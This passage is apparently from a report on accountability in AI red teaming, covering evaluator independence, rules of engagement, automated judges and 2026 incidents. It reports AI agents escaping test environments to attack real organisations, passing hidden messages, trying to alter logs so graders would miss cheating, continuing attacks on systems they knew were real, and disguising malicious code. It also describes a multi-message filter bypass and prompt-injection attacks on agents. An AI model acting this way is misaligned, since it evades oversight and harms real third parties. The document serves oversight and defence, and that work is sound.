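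The rule has some merit, because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than an anonymous remark. However, the second route works only if the team has enough access to check the claim itself, and the company controls that access too. Asking for an attestation also shows the company what somebody said, and if it approved only a handful of people for interviews, it can probably guess who. A better rule would let the team group several questions so that no single request pointed to one person, and would set a deadline for the company's answer.

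### The dismissals at OpenAI

What employees tell evaluators also depends on what they think will happen to them afterwards. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, although other reports say all three had.

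OpenAI accused three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

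Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

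Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

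Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. So both sides seem to agree that contact with outsiders was part of the reason for the firings, but they dispute whether it broke the rules and whether it was the true motive. People outside OpenAI can't settle either question, because the company has not said what the further breach was.

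CNBC quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is a second-hand report from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear would be understandable if employees didn't know which rule the three had broken.

A contract can reduce the uncertainty. The bank could agree with the evaluators on a written list of what staff may share, name someone to answer doubtful cases within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who follows that person's advice. If the three at OpenAI did break a clear rule, a list like this would help others avoid doing the same; otherwise, they could have cited it in their defence.

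### Who joins the team and how long it stays

According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, likewise needs a state's consent to each inspector sent there, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer can use its power of approval to exclude its best critic. At the bank, that might be the one tester who specialises in attacks spread over several messages.

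If the bank had to give a security reason in writing, it would find it harder to exclude someone for being too good. The team could also report how many people the bank had turned away, without naming them. Readers would learn little from one rejection, but they would wonder about the bank's reasons if there were five.

The contract also has to set how long the team can work on site. OpenAI at first allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in two days. It later agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, and the team used them to resolve questions about its draft. Because every extra day needed OpenAI's agreement, a less cooperative company could have ended the work before those questions were resolved.

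A fixed period helps both sides plan, but the team may find its best lead just before the period ends. The alternative is to stop when the team has finished the agreed tests, with an upper limit so that the bank doesn't have to host it indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because AI systems change fast. A three-week visit each year would leave the developer unobserved about 94 per cent of the time. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and one of its bank regulators keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

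Evaluators who stay for years may come to see things the way the developer's staff do, as the operator did in the purple-teaming example. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should periodically review the findings. They also warn against letting the developer choose when to hold an assessment, because it may invite evaluators when it expects favorable results.

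### What the developer may remove

Some details should stay out of a public report. If the team printed the four messages before the bank repaired the filter, any thief could copy them. Amodei proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues support the same test and add that evaluators should say whether a redaction is material to their conclusions.

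Here is how the test might apply to the report on the bank's agent:

| Passage | May the bank remove it? |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the four messages, before the repair | Yes, because criminals could use it |
| The terms of the bank's contract with a software supplier | Yes, because they are confidential to a third party |
| The attack worked in six of twenty conversations | No |
| The safety team knew about the weakness two months before launch | No, unless it is legally privileged |

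The term "commercially sensitive" is the weak point. A bad result can drive away customers, so the bank's lawyers could argue that any bad result is commercially sensitive. One way to show the flaw in this argument is to imagine the opposite result. The bank would gladly publish that the attack had failed in all twenty conversations, so the success rate can't be a trade secret. By contrast, the bank would want to keep the terms of its supplier contract private whatever the result.

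Readers can't see what was redacted, so they need the evaluator's statement about the redactions to judge what they can rely on. They can rely on the finding if the evaluator writes, "The bank removed the wording of the messages, which does not affect our conclusion," but they shouldn't rely on the repair if the evaluator writes, "The bank removed most of the evidence that the repair worked."

OpenAI's arrangements have varied. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, but the investigators could discuss how significant the redactions were. In the test of its monitoring that summer, OpenAI could remove sensitive information and the evaluators could not disclose that it had done so. Apollo's agreement is better for readers because Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask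 it to remove information that is confidential but not information that is merely unfavourable. But OpenAI's requests can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may sometimes have to trust Apollo's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

### Who writes and publishes the report

Editorial control is the right to decide what a report concludes, even if the developer can redact parts of it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said outsiders who tested a released model on their own could publish freely, but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release red-teaming. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Even if an evaluator did honest work, OpenAI could therefore keep the parts it disliked from being published.

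METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) shows that an evaluator can get extensive access to companies' information but may have to leave some of it out of its report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and answered its detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use of AI and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues say METR could publish the report without the companies' approval. But METR acknowledged in the report that some supporting context was missing and that it had not marked each omission. Readers can therefore treat the conclusions as METR's own, but when the evidence for one looks thin, they can't tell whether METR had little evidence or had to leave some out.

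The four companies took part voluntarily, so METR had to offer terms they would accept. Marking every omission would have made the report more useful, but only if the companies had still agreed to take part.

METR and Redwood conceded more control over publication when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future. They still found weaknesses despite the publishing restrictions, because they had the access they needed inside OpenAI. A confidential report can help a developer repair its systems, but customers can't use it to judge whether those systems are safe. A developer that cites an assessment as public evidence of safety should therefore accept a fuller public report.

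Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also discuss an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would distort what the public sees. Suppose evaluators assess 20 developers and find serious flaws at ten. If six of those ten block their reports, the public sees 14 reports, of which ten (71 per cent) are clean, even though only half of the developers were. The distortion is easier to spot if developers must still disclose the purpose and dates of each assessment, because readers can count six assessments without a report.

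A developer can also suppress a report by delaying it. OpenAI's September principles give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, which is sensible if that time is limited. If the bank's contract says the team may publish "after the repair", the bank can delay the report by putting off the repair.

### Legal protection

The operator at the bank tries to obtain account balances that she has no right to see. Without the bank's permission, that could expose her to legal action. A safe harbour is a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract include one and also protect evaluators who report findings through the agreed process. Without these protections, evaluators may avoid risky tests or soften their conclusions. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI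 developers also promise not to suspend the accounts of good-faith testers, since losing an account would prevent most testing.

The contract should define the scope clearly. The operator is safe if she uses the four-message trick on a test account, but she should not expect protection if she tries it on a real customer's account to prove a point. The bank's promise binds only the bank, so a customer could still sue her. The team may want the bank to agree to pay her legal costs if that happens.

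Courts can override a confidentiality clause. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. Developers may therefore hesitate to let evaluators write down anything that could help someone sue them. A contract can't remove that risk, but it can require evaluators to tell the developer about a legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material private.

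Confidentiality clauses also need an exception for whistleblowing. Suppose the operator discovers that real customers' data has leaked and that the bank has hidden this from its regulator. The bank could argue that the leak was outside the scope of her work and that she learned about it in confidence. Unless the contract preserves her right to go to the regulator, she may keep quiet rather than risk a court case over whether the bank is right.

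## Naming the people who run the tests

A contract can specify what testers may see and publish but name only the firm that employs them. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the bank's fraud monitor shows thousands of requests for account balances, each worded slightly differently. The engineer on duty has heard that a test is going on but doesn't know whether these requests are part of it. Blocking them may spoil a week's work, but if they come from a thief and he leaves them alone, balances may leak until Monday.

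If he has the operator's name and number, he can call her. She checks her log and finds that most of the requests are hers and about 200 are not. Without her, he might have assumed that all of them came from the test and missed the thief.

The bank has other practical reasons to want a name. Its written permission to attack the agent should list people, because permission given to "the firm" lets any employee also attack the mobile banking app and later say he thought it was included. The bank also needs a named person who can stop the test. If the attacks start locking customers out of their accounts, the engineer can see the damage but can't switch off software that runs on the firm's computers.

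Other reasons to name testers appear only after the test. Suppose the bank's engineers send the four messages from the report thirty times and never get a balance. The operator then remembers that she always began by asking about branch opening hours, which nobody had written down. When the engineers add that question, the attack works again. If the bank couldn't find her, it would probably close a real finding as a false alarm.

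Naming the testers also lets the bank check who did the work, which matters most when the report lists no problems. A firm may use its best-known people to win a contract and then assign its newest staff to the work.

The two sides need to know the operator's name for all of this, but they don't need to publish it. They also need to give her the authority her job requires. If only her manager can halt the test, the bank knows whom to hold responsible but can't stop the test through her.

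### Rules of engagement on one page

Sinha and colleagues treat the rules of engagement as a joint document. The organisation under test sets the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it wants, and it gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection. The red team contributes its experience and agrees to stay within the limits. For the bank's test, one page would be enough:

| Field | Entry |
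|---|---|
| Operator | Name and mobile number. She answers for every run, including those she leaves to software. |
| Deputy | Name and mobile number. He covers the hours when she is off duty and may stop the test without asking her. |
| Developer's contact | A named person at the bank, outside the safety team, whom both sides can reach day and night. |
| Allowed targets | The test copy of the agent and 20 test accounts. Everything else is off limits. |
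| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears; an attack touches anything not on the list of targets; the bank's contact asks; or nobody can reach the operator or the deputy for 15 minutes. Restarting needs the agreement of both the operator and the contact. |
| Log retention | Every conversation, setting and software version, for 12 months after the repair, in a place where the attacking software cannot write. |

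The targets row lists the systems the team may attack, since a list of forbidden systems would leave out any that nobody had thought of. The 15 minutes is a guess and should be shorter if the attack could do harm faster. A rule about restarting is easy to forget, but it is needed because the people who stop a test at night may not be the ones who understand what went wrong.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in supports the caution in the table's last entry. OpenAI said its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automatic grader would not notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, but an operator whose software could edit her only log would not have that reassurance.

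### What computer security already does

Most of this template dates back to at least 2008. NIST's guide to security testing from that year includes sample rules of engagement with places for the names of the test team and of key staff at the organisation being tested, a table of contacts, and criteria for halting the test.

TIBER-EU tests of financial firms need an extra safeguard because a firm's defenders don't know a test is under way. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and its leader manages it from the firm's side. If the defenders spot an intruder and start to raise the alarm, the control team works out whether the intruder is the red team, ideally before anyone calls the police. The control team can also suspend the test if real services are at risk. At the bank, the developer's contact would do this job on a smaller scale.

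CREST, a non-profit body that started in Britain, certifies individual testers as well as firms, so a client can check the credentials of both. To earn its more advanced certificates, testers must attack practice systems under exam conditions, and they must renew the certificates every few years.

AI exercises have adopted the planning part of this practice more than the emergency part. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers how to choose the team, how much access to give it and what guidance it needs. Sinha and colleagues found that AI red teaming often has no explicit way for the testers and the organization being tested to hold each other accountable, and recommended borrowing the rules of engagement to fix this.

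Emergency procedures are now catching up, at least at OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects on-call staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is close to what a control team does, but it adds the useful rule that staff should stop when in doubt.

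AI red teaming doesn't yet seem to have an exam as well established as CREST's. A long enough practical exam would show whether a tester can break a filter, unlike the qualifications that the EU's Code of Practice accepts. Suppose candidates have to find at least 70 per cent of the flaws the examiners planted, and that a good tester finds any given flaw 80 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 50 per cent.

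| Flaws in the exam | Flaws needed to pass | Good testers who pass | Mediocre testers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 30 | 21 | 94% | 2% |

An afternoon's exam with ten flaws to find would thus certify about one in six mediocre testers. Attacks on AI also go out of date quickly, so a certificate from 2023 would be weak evidence of somebody's skill with agents that use a bank's software. And if every member of a red team had to pass, the exam would keep out the amateurs and people from other trades who bring unfamiliar ideas. It makes more sense to require only the operator in charge to have a certificate or a record of past findings that the client can check.

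### When software does the attacking

In these older documents, the operator attacks the system herself or supervises people who do. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), the operator only types a goal in plain English. An AI agent then chooses among more than 45 kinds of attack, writes and runs the code, scores the replies and files the findings. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers work for Dreadnode, the security company whose platform the agent runs on.

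In a test on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, one operator set 68 goals, and the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours. Those attacks comprised 7,727 attempts, or roughly 43 a minute, which is too fast for a person to follow each one. According to the paper, the operator's role was to describe the objectives and review the results.

The paper reports that 85 per cent of the attacks succeeded. It also classes 401 of the 674 attacks as full successes, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals, which gives a success rate of 62 per cent if partial successes count. The higher figure matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. There are 152 more findings than full and partial successes, and the system rated exactly 152 findings low in severity, so the higher figure seems to include 152 attacks that the model refused. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automatic judges can invent or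 exaggerate failures, and their platform lets an operator correct a verdict and record why. But reading 573 findings at two minutes each would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test.

In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate attack because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. An operator who reads only the findings could wrongly conclude that the system withstood that attack.

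The same interview shows that naming people helps reporters know whom to ask. The paper printed some of the harmful outputs word for word. When the reporter asked about this, Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication, which readers may think was wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the target reads, such as an email or a web page. In a repeat of an earlier contest against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. The case for having people write prompt-injection attacks is weakening fast.

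People still made the decisions around those attacks. OpenAI's staff built the training scenarios and specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as success in each one. They also chose to let it attack a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 as well, and cancel another customer's order. The post does not name who approved moving from the simulation to the live machine, or who agreed that a customer's order could be a target. The vending machine put little at risk, but the same step at the bank would expose a real account.

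Anyone who reports such results also has to explain how they came about. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train the model. OpenAI explains this in its post, but a report that quoted only the percentage would mislead readers.

Software is also harder to stop than a human tester, who can be told to stop by phone, because it may be running in hundreds of copies. OpenAI began shutting down the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in on July 19, 2026. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the model family responsible had ended, but on July 29 they found and shut down another copy.

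If software runs the attacks, "operator" has to mean the person who answers for four human decisions. She may take them all herself or share them with colleagues, as long as the record says who did what. For an overnight run of 5,000 attacks on the bank's test agent, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The operator: obtain a balance without passing the identity check |
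| Who approved the targets | The bank's contact: the test copy of the agent and 20 test accounts |
| Who watched the run | The deputy, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., with alerts to his phone and a switch that stops every copy |
| Who read the output | The operator: all 140 claimed successes, and 100 of the 4,860 claimed failures, chosen at random |

The last entry has to give numbers, because "reviewed by a human" could mean that somebody glanced at a dashboard. Even if a reviewer reads the 100 claimed failures and finds no successes that the software missed, the true share of missed successes could still be about 3 per cent, or roughly 145 attacks.

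Dheekonda and colleagues would also leave the operator to judge what risk is acceptable. At the bank, the risk owner makes that decision.

### The tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

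| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who configured the test | OpenAI | Anthropic wrote the instructions for the model; Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied the environment |
| Who was watching | Security staff who responded to alarms; the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running | Nobody in real time |
| How long discovery took | Agents reached the internet on July 8; an alarm on July 19 led to the discovery, and OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on July 20 | The earliest incidents were in April; Anthropic found all three on July 23 and 24 |
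| Who answered for it | OpenAI as a company | Anthropic as a company |

People at OpenAI saw warning signs and had chances to act. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. Those on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

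On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. The leaders of the response didn't realize that agents had been passing one another messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

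A named operator would plausibly have helped on June 27. The staff on call had to judge a test that, as far as OpenAI's account shows, somebody else had set up. Knowing that the activity came from a test may have made it look harmless. An operator with the bank's one-page rules would have had the power to end the run and a written condition for doing so, which the agents met by probing systems outside their task. She would have needed that condition as well as the job title. Without it, she might have given the same advice as the staff, perhaps more readily, because stopping would have meant losing the results.

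She could also have helped before the restart on July 7 by asking whether anyone had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. The signs in May came from training runs rather than from ExploitGym, so the person in charge of ExploitGym might never have heard about them. Outside scrutiny of these decisions was also limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

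Anthropic had no comparable alarm. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. It could find the April runs in July only because it had kept the transcripts. The six runs involved three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular caused the incidents. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. A named person on each side could prevent this sort of mistake if the rules required both to check the connection and sign before the first run. Anthropic listed a careful check of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

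Someone also had to approve the targets. In four of the six runs, the invented company the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributed this to human oversight and said the firm had believed the name matched no real entity. An operator who had to sign the list of targets would have had a reason to spend about a minute looking up each name.

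Reading transcripts would have helped much less. An operator who read a random 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Reading afterwards is also too slow. In one run, the model published a malicious software package that was online for only about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. To intervene, an operator would have needed an alert from automatic monitoring within minutes.

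She also could not have relied on the model to stop. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but another recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system and continued each time.

Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, in an evaluation that the same partner, Irregular, had built. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* says Irregular also ran the environments in an incident that Meta disclosed and in another involving OpenAI's models, separate from the Hugging Face incident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.

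ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* was wrong to name Irregular as the source of every incident known by then, because the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own environment. The article also noted that Irregular lists Google as a customer, but this does not show that a Google model attacked anyone.

When several developers share a testing firm, one configuration mistake can affect them all. An operator at each developer would see only that company's runs. An operator at Irregular responsible for the shared environment could have stopped every client's tests once the first client found the fault. But the firm's public statements came from unnamed spokespeople. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quotes one as saying that Irregular appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". According to ComplexDiscovery,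 another attributed the Meta incident to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

Britain's AISI reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left this incident out of its review of the other four and planned to examine the transcripts separately. It mentioned the incident only briefly and did not say who configured or watched the test, or how long it took to discover the incident. When a government institute tests a company's model, each side may assume that the other is watching, so the rules of engagement should name someone at both to watch the test.

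The posts by OpenAI and Anthropic do not name anyone who configured, ran or watched a test, though both companies may have listed these people internally. Anthropic said it was following the custom of blameless reviews, which look for causes without punishing individuals so that staff will admit mistakes. That is a good reason not to publish the name of whoever left a connection open. But colleagues still need to know who the operator is during the test, so that anyone who notices a problem can reach her before it spreads.

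## Reviewing findings and deciding who must act

When a test ends, the bank has a pile of transcripts and a list of claimed failures. Somebody has to decide which claims are true and how much they matter, and somebody has to act on them. The operator's four messages, which got her a balance in six of twenty conversations, would go through seven steps:

| Step | Who does it | Who may not do it alone, and why |
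|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the finding | The reviewer | The operator, who may repeat a habit she never wrote down |
| Judge whether it is a failure | The reviewer, using the bank's written rule | The safety team, which built the filter around its own reading of the rule |
| Rate the severity | The reviewer, with the head of complaints | The safety team, whose workload and launch date depend on the rating |
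| Record disagreement | Each side, in its own words | A manager who would like one text that everybody accepts |
| Sign | The reviewer who did the checking | A senior colleague who read only the summary |
| Assign a risk owner | The chief executive | The safety team, which might choose someone who can't delay the launch |
| Re-test the repair | A tester who took no part in it | The engineer who made it |

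The chief executive should choose the risk owner before the test starts, when nobody knows how unwelcome the findings will be.

### From a claim to a severity rating

The reviewer works from the operator's log and sends the four messages himself, to the same versions of the agent and the filter. If the safety team has updated the filter since the test, he needs the old version, because a failed attempt against the new one wouldn't show that the original finding was wrong.

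Six successes in twenty attempts give only a rough estimate, and the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 12 per cent. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail about 28 per cent of the time (0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28), so ten failures are not enough to close the finding. Thirty attempts would all fail only about 2 per cent of the time. If all thirty fail, he should call the operator before rejecting the finding.

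Next the reviewer decides whether each incident was a failure. Suppose that in two of the six conversations the agent gave only a rounded figure, "a little over $4,000". The rule is that nobody can learn anything about an account before passing an identity check, so the reviewer counts all six, even though the safety team says the rule protects only exact balances. If the bank thinks the rule is too strict, it can change the rule for the next test.

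Few rules are that clear. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of red-team prompts. They argue that harmfulness depends on testers' choices of prompts, categories and measures, so testers do not simply discover it. The interviewees' professional backgrounds affected whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. For unclear cases, the bank could ask a lawyer and an engineer to judge the same transcripts separately before comparing notes. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting.

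The safety team should see the draft severity rating, because it may know things the reviewer doesn't. Suppose the reviewer assumed the attack exposes all three million of the bank's accounts, and an engineer points out that the agent can't open business accounts, which leaves two million. The reviewer checks this factual correction and changes the number. The engineer also wants to lower the rating from high to medium, because an attack that usually fails would frustrate most thieves. That is a judgement, so the reviewer can reject it. He could answer that at a 30 per cent success rate, a thief who tries five times on the same account gets the balance about 83 per cent of the time.

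### When a model reads the transcripts first

No reviewer can read everything that automated attacks produce, so red teams often have a language model judge the transcripts first. Suppose the bank's automated judge reads 10,000 transcripts, of which 200 (2 per cent) contain real failures. It flags 90 per cent of the real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of the other transcripts (its specificity).

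| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No failure | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the flags, 73 per cent are false alarms, even though both rates sound good, because transcripts without a failure outnumber those with one by 49 to one. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 6.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The reviewer therefore has to read all 670 flagged transcripts, which takes about 22 hours at two minutes each.

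He also has to look for failures among the 9,330 transcripts that the judge passed. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of the 20 failures on average (500 × 20 ÷ 9,330 ≈ 1.07), and about a third of such samples would contain none. If he finds none, the judge could still have missed as many as about 55. He would have to read about 1,300 transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20.

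The sample of 500 is still worth reading because it can reveal a judge that misses many more failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied what model judges miss when they assess agents that carry out transactions for real customers. If the bank's judge caught one in five, the rate in the paper's title, it would miss 160 of the 200 failures, and 500 unflagged transcripts would contain about eight of those it missed.

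A judge's misses may also have a common cause. *Catching One in Five* distinguishes failures confined to one turn of a conversation from those that depend on earlier turns. A judge that scored the bank's conversations one message at a time would miss the four-message trick every time, just as the filter did, so the reviewer should take an extra sample from the longer conversations.

If nobody can read all the flags, the bank can at least correct the count. *Catching One in Five* recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

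true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the correct 2 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the bank wrongly thought the specificity was 94 per cent, the same 670 flags would imply a failure rate of about 0.8 per cent, or 83 failures instead of 200. The formula also doesn't identify which transcripts contain the failures, and the safety team needs to know that to repair them.

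Measurements of real judges vary widely. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defence for models that process audio, compared a model's judgements of 500 answers with people's labels, and the two agreed on 90.8 per cent. The model missed 3 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 they considered safe. All 43 refused a request and then discussed the subject harmlessly. At those rates, the bank's judge would flag about 1,540 transcripts, and only about one in eight would contain a real failure.

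In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several messages, the attack success rates measured by two judges differed by roughly 30 per cent on each of two models. The choice of judge can therefore change the headline result considerably, so the blue team should not make it alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A judge that works well on published tests may therefore do badly at a bank.

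The bank should check its automated judge's accuracy on its own transcripts. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance excludes red teaming, where failures may be so rare that such a sample contains too few of them. A representative sample of 500 of the bank's transcripts would contain only about ten failures. If the judge caught nine of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to almost 100. To measure sensitivity properly, the reviewer has to add many failures that people have already confirmed.

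### Putting disagreement on record

The engineer still thinks the four-message trick deserves a medium rating. A manager might ask him and the reviewer to agree on "medium to high", but then the risk owner would not know that they disagreed or why.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how to record agreement and dissent together. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR divided the argument into 16 claims, rated the reasoning and, where relevant, the evidence for each, and said whether it agreed. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

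METR also graded each objection by its effect on Anthropic's main conclusion:

- A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion.
- A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but did not affect the conclusion.
- A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion.

The published review lists nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. One significant issue concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might learn never to write down a harmful goal, so people reading its reasoning would see little sign of one. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. Because the review is public, readers who doubt that conclusion can see METR's objection for themselves.

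An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The number fell partly because Anthropic improved its report in response. In one case, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, including several about whether training had put pressure on how the model wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

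METR had hoped to compare Anthropic's written answers with what employees said in private interviews, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the written answers, which METR could not publish.

Readers also can't see the objections that METR dropped between drafts. In March 2026, METR addressed this by publishing its reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026). In May, it did the same for Anthropic's assessment of the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026).

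METR's 2025 review names no individual reviewers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names four authors and two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR's review was more independent because it came from outside the company, but readers can more easily tell whom to question about the internal one.

The bank's entry could be short: "The reviewer rates this finding high. The safety team rates it medium because most attempts fail. The bank must repair the filter either way, but the disagreement affects how soon." The bank should keep the entry even if the engineer later changes his mind.

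### Signing for work that nobody could fully check

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its three named investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. They had to sign a report that covered far more material than they could read.

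The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A person would need about 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators couldn't read all of those pages either. They ran twelve searches of the full set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

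The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule it out and were not confident that they would have caught it. They did report several errors:

- An agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- An agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts.
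- One of the attacking agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other attackers had approved the submission.
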